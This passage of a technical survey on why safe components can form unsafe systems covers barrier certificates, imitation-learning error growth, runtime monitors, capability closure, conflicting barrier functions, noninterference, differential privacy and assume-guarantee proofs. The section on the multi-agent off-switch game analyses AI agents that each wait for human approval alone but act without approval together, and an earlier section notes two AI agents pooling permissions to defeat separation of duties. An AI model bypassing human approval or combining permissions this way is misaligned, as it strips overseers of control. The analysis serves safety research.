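*A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) tightens the bound for systems that tend to pull B back down. The method requires the expected next value of B to be at most B/α + β, with α at least 1. If α is above 1 and β is at most 1 − 1/α, the probability of a violation within N steps is at most 1 − (1 − γ)(1 − β)^N. This is the constant-hazard formula, with β as the hazard rate and γ as an initial risk. A computer searches for B among polynomials. Higher-degree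 polynomials tend to give tighter bounds but take longer to find.

For an unbounded run, the plain supermartingale condition with c = 0 is often too strict. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) cites an older result that no supermartingale exists on a bounded set where the noise never vanishes. This agrees with Tkachev and Abate's theorem, since a system that noise can always push out of its safe set has nowhere to settle. When the system has somewhere to settle, *$k$-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes ways to make a certificate easier to find. One of them lets B rise slightly at single steps as long as its expected value does not rise over any k consecutive steps.

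A certificate avoids the grids that made viability kernels slow to compute, but it gives only an upper limit on the risk. For a system with few enough states, one can calculate the risk itself. It is 1 in unsafe states, and in every other state it is the average of the risks of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) uses this recursion for neural networks that steer aircraft away from each other. It divides the continuous states into cells and assumes the worst case within each cell, so its figures can overstate the risk but not understate it.

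### Learned controllers that leave familiar states

A learned controller can raise its own hazard rate by making a mistake. In *imitation learning*, a controller learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. If the recordings come from a driver who stays in the middle of the lane, they contain no examples of what to do near the edge. A small steering error takes the controller there, where it may make more errors.

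*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that when a controller is trained to imitate an expert, its total penalty for mistakes can grow with the square of the run's length. Suppose the controller picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the controller's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. T is squared because the controller has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can ruin up to T steps. If ε = 0.001 and the first mistake ruins every later step, the controller makes an average of about 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, almost four times as many.

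For a harm that counts only once, such as a crash, the upper limit on the risk grows linearly with the number of steps. If the expert never crashes, the controller can crash only after departing from the expert's actions, and until then it is in states that the expert visits. By the union bound, the probability of a crash within T steps is therefore at most Tε. This limit is useful only when mistakes are very rare. With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, Tε is 10, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

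A better guarantee is possible when most mistakes are recoverable. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves that the extra loss over T steps is at most uTε, where ε is the controller's error rate in the states it reaches itself and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. Suppose the controller errs at 1% of its steps, but an expert taking over after an error would almost always recover, so each error adds at most 0.0001 to the probability of a crash. Over 1,000 steps, the extra risk is then at most 0.1%. If a single error can lead to a state from which even the expert cannot avoid a crash, u is large and the bound is weak.

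To get a low error rate in those states, Ross and colleagues let the controller drive while the expert records what the controller should have done. They add these examples to the training data, retrain the controller and repeat. This method, called DAgger, outperformed earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., but it needs an expert available during training and a setting where the controller's mistakes do no harm.

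*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can question the expert during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that this worst case depends on having to learn a separate rule for each step. Plain copying needs only linearly more demonstrations as the run gets longer if the controller uses the same rule at every step, the expert's actions are not random, and the controller can represent the expert's rule exactly. If the total reward is also limited to a fixed range, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the run's length.

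The improvement comes from training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the controller more when it assigned the expert's actions a lower probability. Foster and colleagues use this loss to bound how far the controller's behaviour departs from the expert's over a whole run, instead of bounding the error at each step and summing the bounds. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the controllers did no worse, relative to the expert, on longer runs. But when the expert's own actions are random, the performance gap between controller and expert can again grow quadratically with the length of the run.

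The problem is worse for controllers whose actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, because a learned copy almost never matches the expert exactly. If a system amplifies errors by 10% per step, an error of 1 millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that exponential growth can occur even when the system damps errors out both on its own and under the expert's control. The learner does not know exactly how the system responds to its actions, so the proof uses two systems that both fit the demonstrations. Any smooth, deterministic controller that copies the expert well destabilises one of them.

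This is a worst case. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' tests also had continuous actions but showed no such growth. Simchowitz and colleagues also find ways to avoid it. Plain copying works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states, and in their simulations a controller that committed to several actions at a time accumulated much less error. But they prove that if the system itself amplifies errors, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can rule out exponential growth.

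### A guarantee for each step or for the whole run

Statistical guarantees have the same problem. Suppose a robot predicts where a pedestrian will be at each of the next 20 steps, and draws a region for each step that contains the pedestrian 95% of the time. A planner that avoids all 20 regions is guaranteed to avoid the pedestrian only if every region is correct. The chance of that is below 95% unless the prediction errors always coincide. It is 36% if the errors are independent, and if they never coincide, at least one region is wrong in every run.

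The union bound gives a safe way to correct for errors that add up over many steps. To allow a total error of 5% over 20 steps, each step may have an error of at most 0.25%, so each region must be correct 99.75% of the time. Assuming that errors are independent would lower that requirement only to about 99.74%. The main drawbacks are that the regions get larger and that estimating an error that happens once in 400 cases takes hundreds of examples.

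If errors tend to occur together, calibrating on whole runs works better. The engineer records the largest prediction error in each run and chooses a margin that 95% of runs stay within. That margin covers all 20 steps at once, but only for runs like the recorded ones. If pedestrians react to the robot, a planner that uses the new margin may change their behaviour and make the margin invalid, much as a learned controller moves into states it was not trained on.

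Over a run of unlimited length, any fixed allowance for error at each step, however small, adds up to infinity. One remedy is to shrink the allowance over time. For example, an allowance of 5% divided by t(t + 1) at step t starts at 2.5% and adds up to 5% over an endless run. Another remedy is to use a supermartingale. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) does this to check whether a certificate still holds after deployment. Its monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets at each step that the certificate's value will rise by more than the certificate allows on average. While the certificate holds, no betting strategy can make money on average, so an alarm set to go off when the monitor's money reaches 20 units has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however long the system runs.

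In one example, a robot moves 0.01 units towards a target on most steps but slips back the same distance on a quarter of them. A bet might multiply the monitor's wealth by 1.3 after a slip and by 0.9 after a forward step, which yields no gain on average at that slip rate. If a steeper slope makes the robot slip half the time, the bet gains about 10% per step on average, and the wealth typically passes 20 after about 40 steps. The monitor can therefore detect that the model behind a certificate was wrong, but gathering the evidence takes time, and a violation can happen before the alarm.

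## Why safe components can form an unsafe system

The failures described so far built up over many steps. Components can also fail as soon as they run together, even if each would stay safe however long it ran alone.

### Capabilities that combine

An employee who can only add suppliers to a company's accounts cannot use that permission alone to steal money. Neither can an employee who can only approve payments to suppliers already on the list. Someone with both permissions can invent a supplier and pay it. Companies therefore give the two permissions to different people, which accountants call separation of duties. If a company gives one permission to each of two AI agents and an attacker can instruct both, the separation no longer protects the company.

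Spera (2026) formalized this pattern in the theorem about two agents mentioned at the start. The model has a finite set V of capabilities and a list of rules. A rule (S, T) means that anyone who has every capability in S can obtain every capability in T. The *closure* of a set A of capabilities, written cl(A), is the set reached by starting with A and applying the rules until they add nothing new. Some capabilities are forbidden, and A is safe if cl(A) contains none of them.

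The smallest example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and the forbidden f, and a single rule that u₁ and u₂ together give f. The rule does not apply to u₁ or u₂ alone, so cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which are both safe. But cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe. This proves that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe.

The example needs a rule with two preconditions. If every rule had only one, we could trace each new capability back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability. That capability belongs to A or to B, so cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and if neither closure contains f, the union doesn't either. A diagram with arrows from one capability to another therefore cannot show the problem. Adding a box labelled "has both u₁ and u₂" doesn't help, because reaching that box would itself take a rule with two preconditions.

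Spera concludes that any design that relies only on checks of individual components is incomplete, however carefully people build the components. That conclusion goes further than the theorem. If no rule produces u₁, a company can forbid every agent to hold it and check each agent separately, and then no group of these agents can reach f. The local check works because it is stricter than "this agent cannot reach f alone", much as the condition on the car's speed was stricter than "distance above zero". The drawback is that no agent may use u₁, even though it is harmless by itself.

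The model also leaves out safeguards, such as a car's brakes, whose removal can make a system unsafe. In the model, removing a capability from a safe set always leaves a safe set, because having fewer capabilities cannot enlarge the closure.

Some of Spera's other results are wrong, and the three-capability example refutes one of them, the claim that the size of the closure is *submodular*. This would mean that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Starting from nothing, u₁ alone adds one capability and u₂ alone adds one, but together they add three. So u₂ adds two capabilities when u₁ is already present, and this larger gain is what makes the combination dangerous.

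A greedy search, which always picks the capability with the largest immediate gain, can miss capabilities that are powerful only in combination. Suppose u₁ and u₂ together unlock 100 other capabilities but unlock none alone, while v₁ and v₂ each unlock one. With two picks, the greedy search takes v₁ and v₂ and gains 4 capabilities, counting the picks themselves, while u₁ and u₂ would have gained 102. This contradicts Spera, who argues from submodularity that a greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain. An auditor who ranked capabilities by what each one adds would also put u₁ and u₂ last, although they are the most powerful pair.

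A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed. To test whether a set B is one, we can compute the closure of B, then the closure of B without each of its members in turn. This takes |B| + 1 closures, each in time roughly proportional to the length of the rule list. Another theorem states that recognising minimal unsafe sets is coNP-complete, which would make it as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Because the test is fast, the theorem could hold only if P = NP, which few researchers believe. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can still be slow, because there can be so many. For example, if reaching f takes 20 stages and there are two ways to pass each stage, there are more than a million.

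Spera also proposes a way to list the capabilities an agent could safely acquire next. The proof relies on a lemma that every such capability is the only missing precondition of some rule. An agent with no capabilities could safely acquire u₁, but it lacks both preconditions of the example's only rule, so the lemma fails too. An audit based on the lemma could overlook the first capability in a dangerous pair.

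None of these errors affects the theorem about unions. One can still check a group of agents without much difficulty by pooling their capabilities and computing a single closure. A follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), proves that the model is equivalent to propositional Datalog, a simple rule language that database researchers have studied for decades. One can therefore use their methods to update the answer when someone adds a tool, without starting again. The difficult part is writing the rule list. If nobody has noticed that u₁ and u₂ together give f, the list will omit that rule and even the pooled check will pass.

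### Safety rules that conflict

Pooling capabilities gives a system more options. Pooling safety rules leaves it with fewer, and sometimes with none.

Control engineers often write such rules as *control barrier functions*. In the convention that Breeden and Panagou use, a barrier function h is zero or negative in the states it protects. In each of those states, some allowed control must satisfy

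ḣ ≤ α(−h),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that control, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The value of h may therefore rise towards zero, but only slowly when it is close, and at zero it may not rise at all. The protected states then form a controlled invariant set. In operation, the condition usually serves as a safety filter that changes the proposed action as little as possible.

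Engineers like to design one barrier function for each obstacle and then enforce them all together. Breeden and Panagou show how this can fail. In their example, an agent moves on a plane and can accelerate by u₁ to the right and u₂ upwards, each between −1 and 1. Two walls meet at the origin, and the agent is to their left. When the walls form a right angle, the agent at position (q₁, q₂) must keep κ₁ = q₁ + q₂ and κ₂ = q₁ − q₂ at or below zero.

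For the first wall alone, the strongest response is to accelerate by −1 in both directions, which reduces κ̇₁, the rate of change of κ₁, by 2 per second. The stopping-distance formula for the braking car then gives the barrier function h₁ = κ̇₁ − 2√(−κ₁). The second wall has the same formula, with κ₂ in place of κ₁.

Suppose the agent is at (−0.25, 0) and moves to the right at speed 1. Both κ₁ and κ₂ are −0.25 and rising at a rate of 1, so h₁ and h₂ are both 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. Neither may rise further. Their rates of change are u₁ + u₂ + 2 and u₁ − u₂ + 2, so the agent has to satisfy

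u₁ + u₂ ≤ −2 and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2.

The control (−1, −1) satisfies the first condition, and (−1, 1) satisfies the second. Adding the two conditions and dividing by two gives u₁ ≤ −2, which is beyond the agent's limit of −1, so no allowed control satisfies both. A crash is in fact unavoidable, because the agent needs a distance of 0.5 to stop and the corner is 0.25 away. Each barrier function relies on the agent swerving away from one wall, which takes it towards the other.

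The logical mistake is to go from "for each rule there is an action that satisfies it" to "there is one action that satisfies every rule". Each member of a committee may have a free hour this week even if there is no hour when all of them are free. The mistake is easy to make in notation. *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2022) defines compatible barrier functions using the first, weaker statement, although the condition it then tests is the stronger one.

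More generally, the union of controlled invariant sets is always controlled invariant, but their intersection may not be. To stay in the intersection, the system needs an action at every step that keeps it in both sets, and such an action may not exist.

Tan and Dimarogonas test for conflicts before the controller goes into use. At a given state, they compute the largest margin by which a single control can satisfy all the conditions at once. At the doomed state above, the margin is −1. A positive margin at one point guarantees no conflict nearby, because the conditions cannot change faster than a known rate. Their algorithm covers the safe set with cubes, tests the centre of each one and divides any cube it cannot settle. If it finishes, its answer is exact. It always finishes when the rules are compatible with some margin to spare, but the number of cubes grows quickly as variables are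 added, as it does with the grids used for viability kernels.

Breeden and Panagou's remedy lets engineers keep designing one barrier function at a time. Each function must work with a smaller set of controls than the agent has, so that the agent's combined response to several walls stays within its actual limits. For this agent, one suitable set is |u₁| + |u₂| ≤ 0.83. They also allow a larger set, |u₁| + |u₂| ≤ 1, if the agent can always satisfy each condition by pushing directly away from the wall. The table applies their formulas to an agent moving at speed 1.

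| | Distance needed when heading into the corner | Distance needed when heading squarely at one wall, far from the other |
|---|---|---|
| Original barrier functions | 0.25 (unsafe) | 0.35 |
| Shortest possible stop | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Designed for the larger reduced set | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Designed for the smaller reduced set | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Near the corner, the remedy has little or no downside. Far from the corner, where only one wall matters and the rules don't conflict, the agent has to start braking at least twice as far away as necessary, because each rule is designed without information about where it will conflict with the others.

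The remedy also requires that the rules not push in opposing directions, meaning that the directions in which the control affects any two barrier functions may be at most 90 degrees apart. The walls in the example just meet this condition, but those of a sharper corner would not. Breeden and Panagou give an algorithm that searches for states where the rules conflict and adds new barrier functions to exclude them. In a simulation of a spacecraft that had to avoid pointing an instrument in two directions, the algorithm added two barrier functions to the original two. This took about 18 minutes, or 0.3 seconds with sampling ten times as coarse. With this algorithm, the rules are no longer designed separately, because each new rule depends on the conflicts among the earlier ones.

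Another approach is to merge the rules into one. Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees*, combine several barrier functions into a smooth approximation of the smallest of them. In their convention positive values are safe, and the approximation never exceeds the true minimum, so keeping it positive keeps all of them positive. They also treat the limits on the controls as barrier functions. Merging leaves only one condition, so no two can conflict, but the proof assumes that the control can influence the merged function everywhere on the boundary of its safe set. If two rules push the control in exactly opposite directions there, their effects can cancel and the assumption fails, so someone still has to check for this kind of conflict.

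### Secrets that leak when systems are connected

The email about lunch showed that a leak can be invisible in any single run. A system has no leaks if what outsiders see does not depend on secret inputs, a property called *noninterference*. Some systems make unpredictable choices, so the same inputs can produce different outputs. For these systems, a common definition requires that for every run and every other set of secret inputs, some run with those inputs looks the same to outsiders.

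In the late 1980s, the computer scientist Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each have this property but lose it when connected. His example can be pictured as two offices that each send and receive any number of secret messages. At closing time, each office publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages it sent and received that day was odd or even.

Office A's announcement alone reveals nothing about the messages it received. If office A announces "odd", it may have received three messages and sent two, or received four and sent one. The same is true of office B.

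When the two offices are connected, each behaves exactly as before, but everything A sends now goes to B and everything B sends goes to A. A also receives secret messages from elsewhere and B does not, so their counts differ only by the number of those messages. If one office announces "odd" and the other "even", anyone who hears both knows that an odd number of messages came from elsewhere. If the announcements match, the number was even.

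Formal safety properties survive connection because they apply to each run separately, and connecting two systems gives neither of them any new runs. But it usually removes runs, because each system's behavior must now be compatible with the other's. Noninterference can then fail, because it requires certain runs to exist. Before the connection, A could hide an extra message from elsewhere by sending one more message itself. Afterwards, that message also changes B's count, so the run no longer looks the same to outsiders.

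Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called properties of whole sets of runs *hyperproperties*. Not all hyperproperties fail in this way. For example, one hyperproperty requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs. Removing runs cannot violate it, because every remaining pair already met the requirement. The hyperproperties that can fail when runs are removed are those that require certain other runs to exist.

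Failure rates are similarly fragile because they also describe a collection of runs, not any single run. Suppose a component fails on 10 of 1,000 requests. If someone puts another component in front of it that handles 980 easy requests and passes on the other 20, including the 10 it fails on, the original component's failure rate rises from 1% to 50% even though the component itself has not changed.

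McCullough also found a stricter condition, *restrictiveness*, that still holds when systems that meet it are connected. These offices don't meet it, because a secret message that arrives just before closing can change the announcement when there is no time left to send another message to hide the change. As with the ban on u₁ and the reduced set of controls, making the property hold for the whole system meant requiring more of each part.

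### Agents that stop waiting for approval

A guarantee about an agent's choices can also depend on what other agents do. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people oversee it and switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled an agent that can act at once, switch itself off or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. The action is worth the same to both of them, but the agent is unsure how much. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is at least as good as either alternative, because the person will approve good actions and stop bad ones.

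A person who makes mistakes gives the agent a reason not to wait. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculate when this reason wins. They assume that the agent's belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the person approves the action with probability e^(u/β)/(e^(u/β) + 1). A larger β means more mistakes. Waiting is the agent's best choice exactly when

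|μ| ≤ σ²/2β.

With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent waits as long as the mean is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Agrawal and colleagues then consider two agents that each control an advertising campaign and answer to the same manager. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone, and the other agent's campaign to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. The table shows the value each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

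| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers to wait, since 0.49 is more than 0.48. The same holds for agent 2, so both are corrigible when tested alone. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 prefers to act, since 0.41 is more than 0.39, and then agent 2 prefers to act as well. Both acting without approval is the only pair of choices that neither agent would want to change on its own. By their own estimates, both would do better if both waited.

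Each agent acts because it expects the other campaign to lose money, and waiting would let the manager run only that campaign. Agrawal and colleagues show that when the other agent acts, an agent's choice depends on the *marginal contribution* of its own action, which is the difference that action makes to the total. For agent 1 this is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂, or 0.4(u₁ − u₂), which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. By the formula above, agent 1 would wait only if the mean were at most 0.16.

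When the joint value is the sum of the two actions' values, the marginal contribution of agent 1's action is u₁, whatever agent 2 does. Corrigibility then composes for any number of agents. Agrawal and colleagues call this case "knife-edge" because adding even a small constant to the joint value can stop corrigibility from composing. If the constant is 0.15, an agent with a mean of 0.4 stops waiting, because 0.55 exceeds the limit of 0.5, but an agent with a mean of 0.2 still waits. A designer who knew how strongly the agents' actions could affect each other could require a margin in the individual test, just as Breeden and Panagou reserve part of the control.

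The result also depends on the manager's mistakes. With β = 1, the manager would have about a 27% chance of approving a campaign that loses 1. If the manager always chose the most valuable option, both agents would have a reason to wait, whatever they believed about the campaigns and however the values combined, because neither could make a better choice itself.

An earlier version of the paper has a simpler game in which the outcome depends only on what each player expects the other to do. Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the one that waited gets 2. Waiting is best if the other system waits, and acting is best if the other acts, so both outcomes are stable. Testing each system with the other switched off would never reveal the worse outcome,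 in which both act.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) cites this work for the claim that a group of agents does not necessarily have the safety properties of its members. The games establish this, but they do not show that deployed agents reason this way, since the model assumes that the agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and know each other's beliefs. The individual test gives a conditional guarantee. It assumes that every other agent is off, which is false whenever the agents are used together.

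### Privacy losses that add up

*Differential privacy* is a guarantee about information that does combine predictably. It applies to programs that publish statistics about people after adding random noise. A program M has privacy loss at most ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

If ε is small, the output is almost as likely with a person's data as without it, so it reveals little about that person.

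For example, a survey might ask people whether they have ever taken drugs. Each person secretly answers truthfully with probability 3/4 and lies otherwise. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone who has taken drugs as from someone who hasn't, so the privacy loss is ln 3, or about 1.1. The researcher can still estimate the overall rate because they know the probability of a lie.

If a second program has a loss of at most δ and uses its own independent noise, publishing both results has a loss of at most ε + δ. One person's record can change the probability of any first result by a factor of at most e^ε, and of any second result by at most e^δ. These probabilities multiply, so the probability of both results changes by a factor of at most e^(ε + δ). This still holds if someone chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. If people answer the same survey question twice,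 with fresh randomness each time, two "yes" answers are nine times as likely from someone who has taken drugs as from someone who hasn't, so the loss is ln 9, twice the loss of ln 3 from answering once.

Differential privacy is also a hyperproperty, because it compares a program's behavior on different databases. It combines better than noninterference partly because it allows some leakage. Two programs that each have a privacy loss of 0.1 can have a larger loss together, but it is at most 0.2. The guarantee holds whatever else an observer knows, so other publications add their own losses but cannot invalidate it.

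The noise must be independent. Suppose one office publishes the number of patients with a disease plus random noise, and another publishes the number of those patients who are under 60 plus the same noise. Each figure alone can protect everyone's privacy. But subtracting one from the other cancels the noise and gives the exact number of patients aged 60 or over, and there may be only one. The offices that counted the same messages had a similar problem, since each relied on randomness that the other's announcement gave away.

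When the noise is independent, a running total of the losses is enough to enforce a limit on the whole system. A database manager can keep this total, like the one for the agent with $50 to spend, and refuse any question that would push it over the limit. Every program with access to the data has to share the same limit.

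## Proof rules that combine component guarantees, and their limits

Privacy losses add up because each program keeps its guarantee whatever the others publish, as long as its noise is independent. Most components have weaker guarantees. A speed controller, for example, keeps a car away from a wall only if its distance readings are roughly right. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* combines conditional guarantees like this one into a proof about the whole system.

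### When one component relies on another

The simplest rule, which Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) describe in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, requires two proofs:

1. Component M₁ ensures P whenever A holds.
2. Component M₂ ensures A.

The system made of M₁ and M₂ therefore ensures P. Every run of the combined system is also a possible run of each component, so M₂ ensures that A holds on that run, and M₁ then ensures that P holds.

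Let M₂ be a distance sensor, and let A be its guarantee that the reading r is always within 2 m of the true distance d to the wall. Let M₁ be the speed controller of the car from the earlier examples, which can slow down by 5 m/s each second, and let P be "the car never goes past the wall". The controller brakes fully whenever v² ≥ 10(r − 2), and otherwise does not intervene. Under A, the true distance is at least r − 2, so v² is below 10d whenever the controller is not braking. Full braking preserves v² ≤ 10d, so a car that starts with enough room to stop always has enough. At 20 m/s, the controller starts to brake when the reading falls to 42 m.

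The proof about the controller doesn't depend on how the sensor works, so an engineer who replaces the sensor has to redo only the proof about the sensor. Separate proofs also save computation, because the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of components. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, call this growth the main limitation of automatic checking in practice.

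If the sensor overestimates the distance by 5 m, A is false and the car brakes too late, as in the earlier example. The controller's guarantee still holds, because it requires P only when A is true.

### When two components rely on each other

Suppose the sensor is guaranteed to be accurate only while the car stays below 25 m/s, and the controller is guaranteed to keep the car below 25 m/s only while the readings are accurate. Each component assumes what the other guarantees. Together, these guarantees don't establish that the car stays below 25 m/s or that the readings are accurate, because "A if B" and "B if A" are both true when A and B are both false. Both guarantees can therefore be met while the car is speeding and the readings are inaccurate.

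*Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) explains that such cases are subtle because a component's guarantee applies only while its environment behaves correctly, and that environment includes the other components. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) deals with this by requiring each guarantee to hold through step n + 1 if the assumption about the environment has held through step n. The guarantee must also hold at the first step, whatever the environment does.

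If the sensor and the controller both satisfy specifications of this stronger kind, we can prove both guarantees by induction. Both hold at the first step. If both have held through step n, then each component's assumption has held through step n, so both guarantees hold at step n + 1. Neither guarantee can fail before the other, and they can't both fail at the same step.

The extra step is realistic if the controller sets the next speed from readings it already has, and the sensor computes its next reading from measurements taken at the current speed. If each promise depended on the other component's behavior at the same instant, both could fail together without either being at fault.

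Abadi and Lamport had earlier used the more obvious form, "the assumption implies the guarantee". This form lets a component break its guarantee if its environment will later break the assumption. No real component can exploit this, because it would have to predict what its environment will do. The two forms therefore allow the same implementations, but the stronger one leads to simpler proof rules.

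The induction works for safety properties but not for liveness properties. Abadi and Lamport show this with two variables, c and d, that both start at 0. One process repeatedly sets c to the value of d, and another repeatedly sets d to the value of c.

Suppose the processes' guarantees are "c is always 0" and "d is always 0". Each process meets its guarantee as long as the other does, so neither can be the first to violate it, and both variables stay at 0. Now suppose the guarantees are "c eventually equals 1" and "d eventually equals 1". Each process would still meet its guarantee if the other did, because it would copy the 1. But both variables stay at 0 forever, so both guarantees fail. There is no first violation to rule out, because at every step each process could still meet its guarantee later. Abadi and Lamport call these failures "sins of omission".

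Adding a deadline removes the problem, because "c equals 1 by step 10" is a safety property, and so is the same guarantee about d. At step 10, c is still 0, although d had not missed its own deadline by step 9. The first process therefore violates the stronger form of its guarantee, so the rule does not apply and no false conclusion follows. Tsay gives rules that allow liveness properties as assumptions, but Abadi and Lamport write their assumptions as safety properties in practice.

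Abadi and Lamport's Composition Theorem extends the argument to any number of components, with an assumption E about the world outside the system. Apart from some technical details, it requires that E and the components' guarantees together imply both every component's assumption and the guarantee wanted for the whole system. When they published the theorem, Abadi and Lamport had applied it only to toy examples.

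### True properties that the rules cannot prove

A sound rule, which never proves anything false, may still fail to prove something true. Namjoshi and Trefler give an example with two programs that juggle four tokens. Each program has a left and a right hand, and all four hands start full. At every step, each left hand receives whatever was in the other program's right hand, and each right hand receives whatever was in the same program's left hand. All four hands therefore stay full.

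Suppose we want to prove only that both left hands are always full. A circular proof would let each program assume that the other's left hand has been full so far. This isn't enough, because the next token comes from the other program's right hand, which no guarantee covers. The proof works once each program also guarantees that its right hand stays full. Similarly, the proof about the counter needed the extra fact that the counter never reaches 4.

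Maier (2003), in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, proves that some gaps of this kind are unavoidable. A circular rule needs an extra condition, such as the one-step lead, to be sound. Maier calls the rule complete if this condition never excludes a case where the rule's conclusion would have been true. The rule is compositional if it never requires examining both components together, even to check the extra condition. Maier shows that no circular rule can be all of sound, complete and compositional, even if it is used only to prove safety properties.

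To illustrate the proof, suppose a vault opens only if two guards enter the same code. Each guard knows one code, and we want to prove that the vault stays shut, which is true if the codes differ. A compositional rule lets us ask a fixed number of yes-or-no questions about each guard, but none about the two together. Ten questions have at most 1,024 sets of answers, so if there are 1,025 possible codes, two of them, say k and m, must give the same answers. The rule must then treat guards with codes k and m, who can't open the vault, the same as guards who both have m, who can. If it accepts both pairs it is unsound, and if it rejects both it is incomplete.

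In practice, designers keep the rules sound and accept that some safe systems will go unproved unless someone supplies extra facts. For the vault, the extra facts could be that the first guard's code starts with 7 and that the second guard's does not. Each fact concerns only one guard, but choosing a useful pair requires thinking about both. Maier concludes that splitting up a system makes the individual checks easier but the search for a proof harder.

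Namjoshi and Trefler provide a circular rule that can prove every true property in their setting if the user supplies the right extra facts. This doesn't contradict Maier, whose theorem concerns rules without such additions. For two components, facts about the variables they share are enough, if any outside assumption also concerns only those variables. But the result shows only that suitable facts exist, and they may be hard to find or use. The proof that the rule is complete uses a full description of each component's behaviour at the interface, which could be very complicated in a real system.

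### How contracts break between layers

A contract consists of a component's guarantee and the assumptions behind it. One contract *refines* another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. For example, the sensor above was accurate to 2 m at speeds up to 25 m/s. The contract of a sensor accurate to 1 m at speeds up to 30 m/s refines that one, so an engineer can install the new sensor without redoing the proof about the controller. The contract of a sensor accurate to 1 m only up to 20 m/s does not refine it, even though the sensor is more precise, because it assumes a lower top speed.

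Two components are *compatible* if they can be connected at all. In the state-machine models that Maier discusses, this means they never both set the same variable. For example, adaptive cruise control and a collision-avoidance system are incompatible if they both set the throttle.

Even compatible layers can have contracts that don't match. Suppose a planner sends target speeds to a speed controller, whose contract guarantees that the car will reach each target within a second. Because the car can slow by at most 5 m/s each second, the guarantee holds only for reductions of up to 5 m/s. If the planner sends a target of 10 m/s when the car is moving at 20 m/s, the car takes two seconds to slow down and ends up 5 m further along the road than planned. If the controller's contract states its *operating range*, comparing the two contracts will show that the planner's targets can fall outside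 it. Păsăreanu and colleagues give the example of a contract that the car stops within three seconds of detecting a red light. This contract needs a similar limit, because a car that brakes at 5 m/s² can meet it only at speeds up to 15 m/s.

A mismatch of units can pass such a check. Both contracts may describe the target speed as a number from 0 to 40. If the planner sends 36, meaning km/h, and the controller reads it as m/s, the car accelerates to about 130 km/h even though both contracts hold.

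Different *update rates* can leave one layer working with outdated information. If the planner sends a new target once a second instead of ten times a second, a car at 20 m/s can travel 20 m on an old target instead of 2 m. Abadi and Lamport analyse a small version of this problem. Two processes find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b, by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. In the original design, the first process compares the numbers and subtracts b from a in a single action. A more realistic version copies b first, then subtracts the copy. If b changes in between, this version subtracts an outdated value, which the original never does, so it refines the original only on the assumption that b does not change while a is larger. The second process satisfies this assumption because it changes b only when b is larger.

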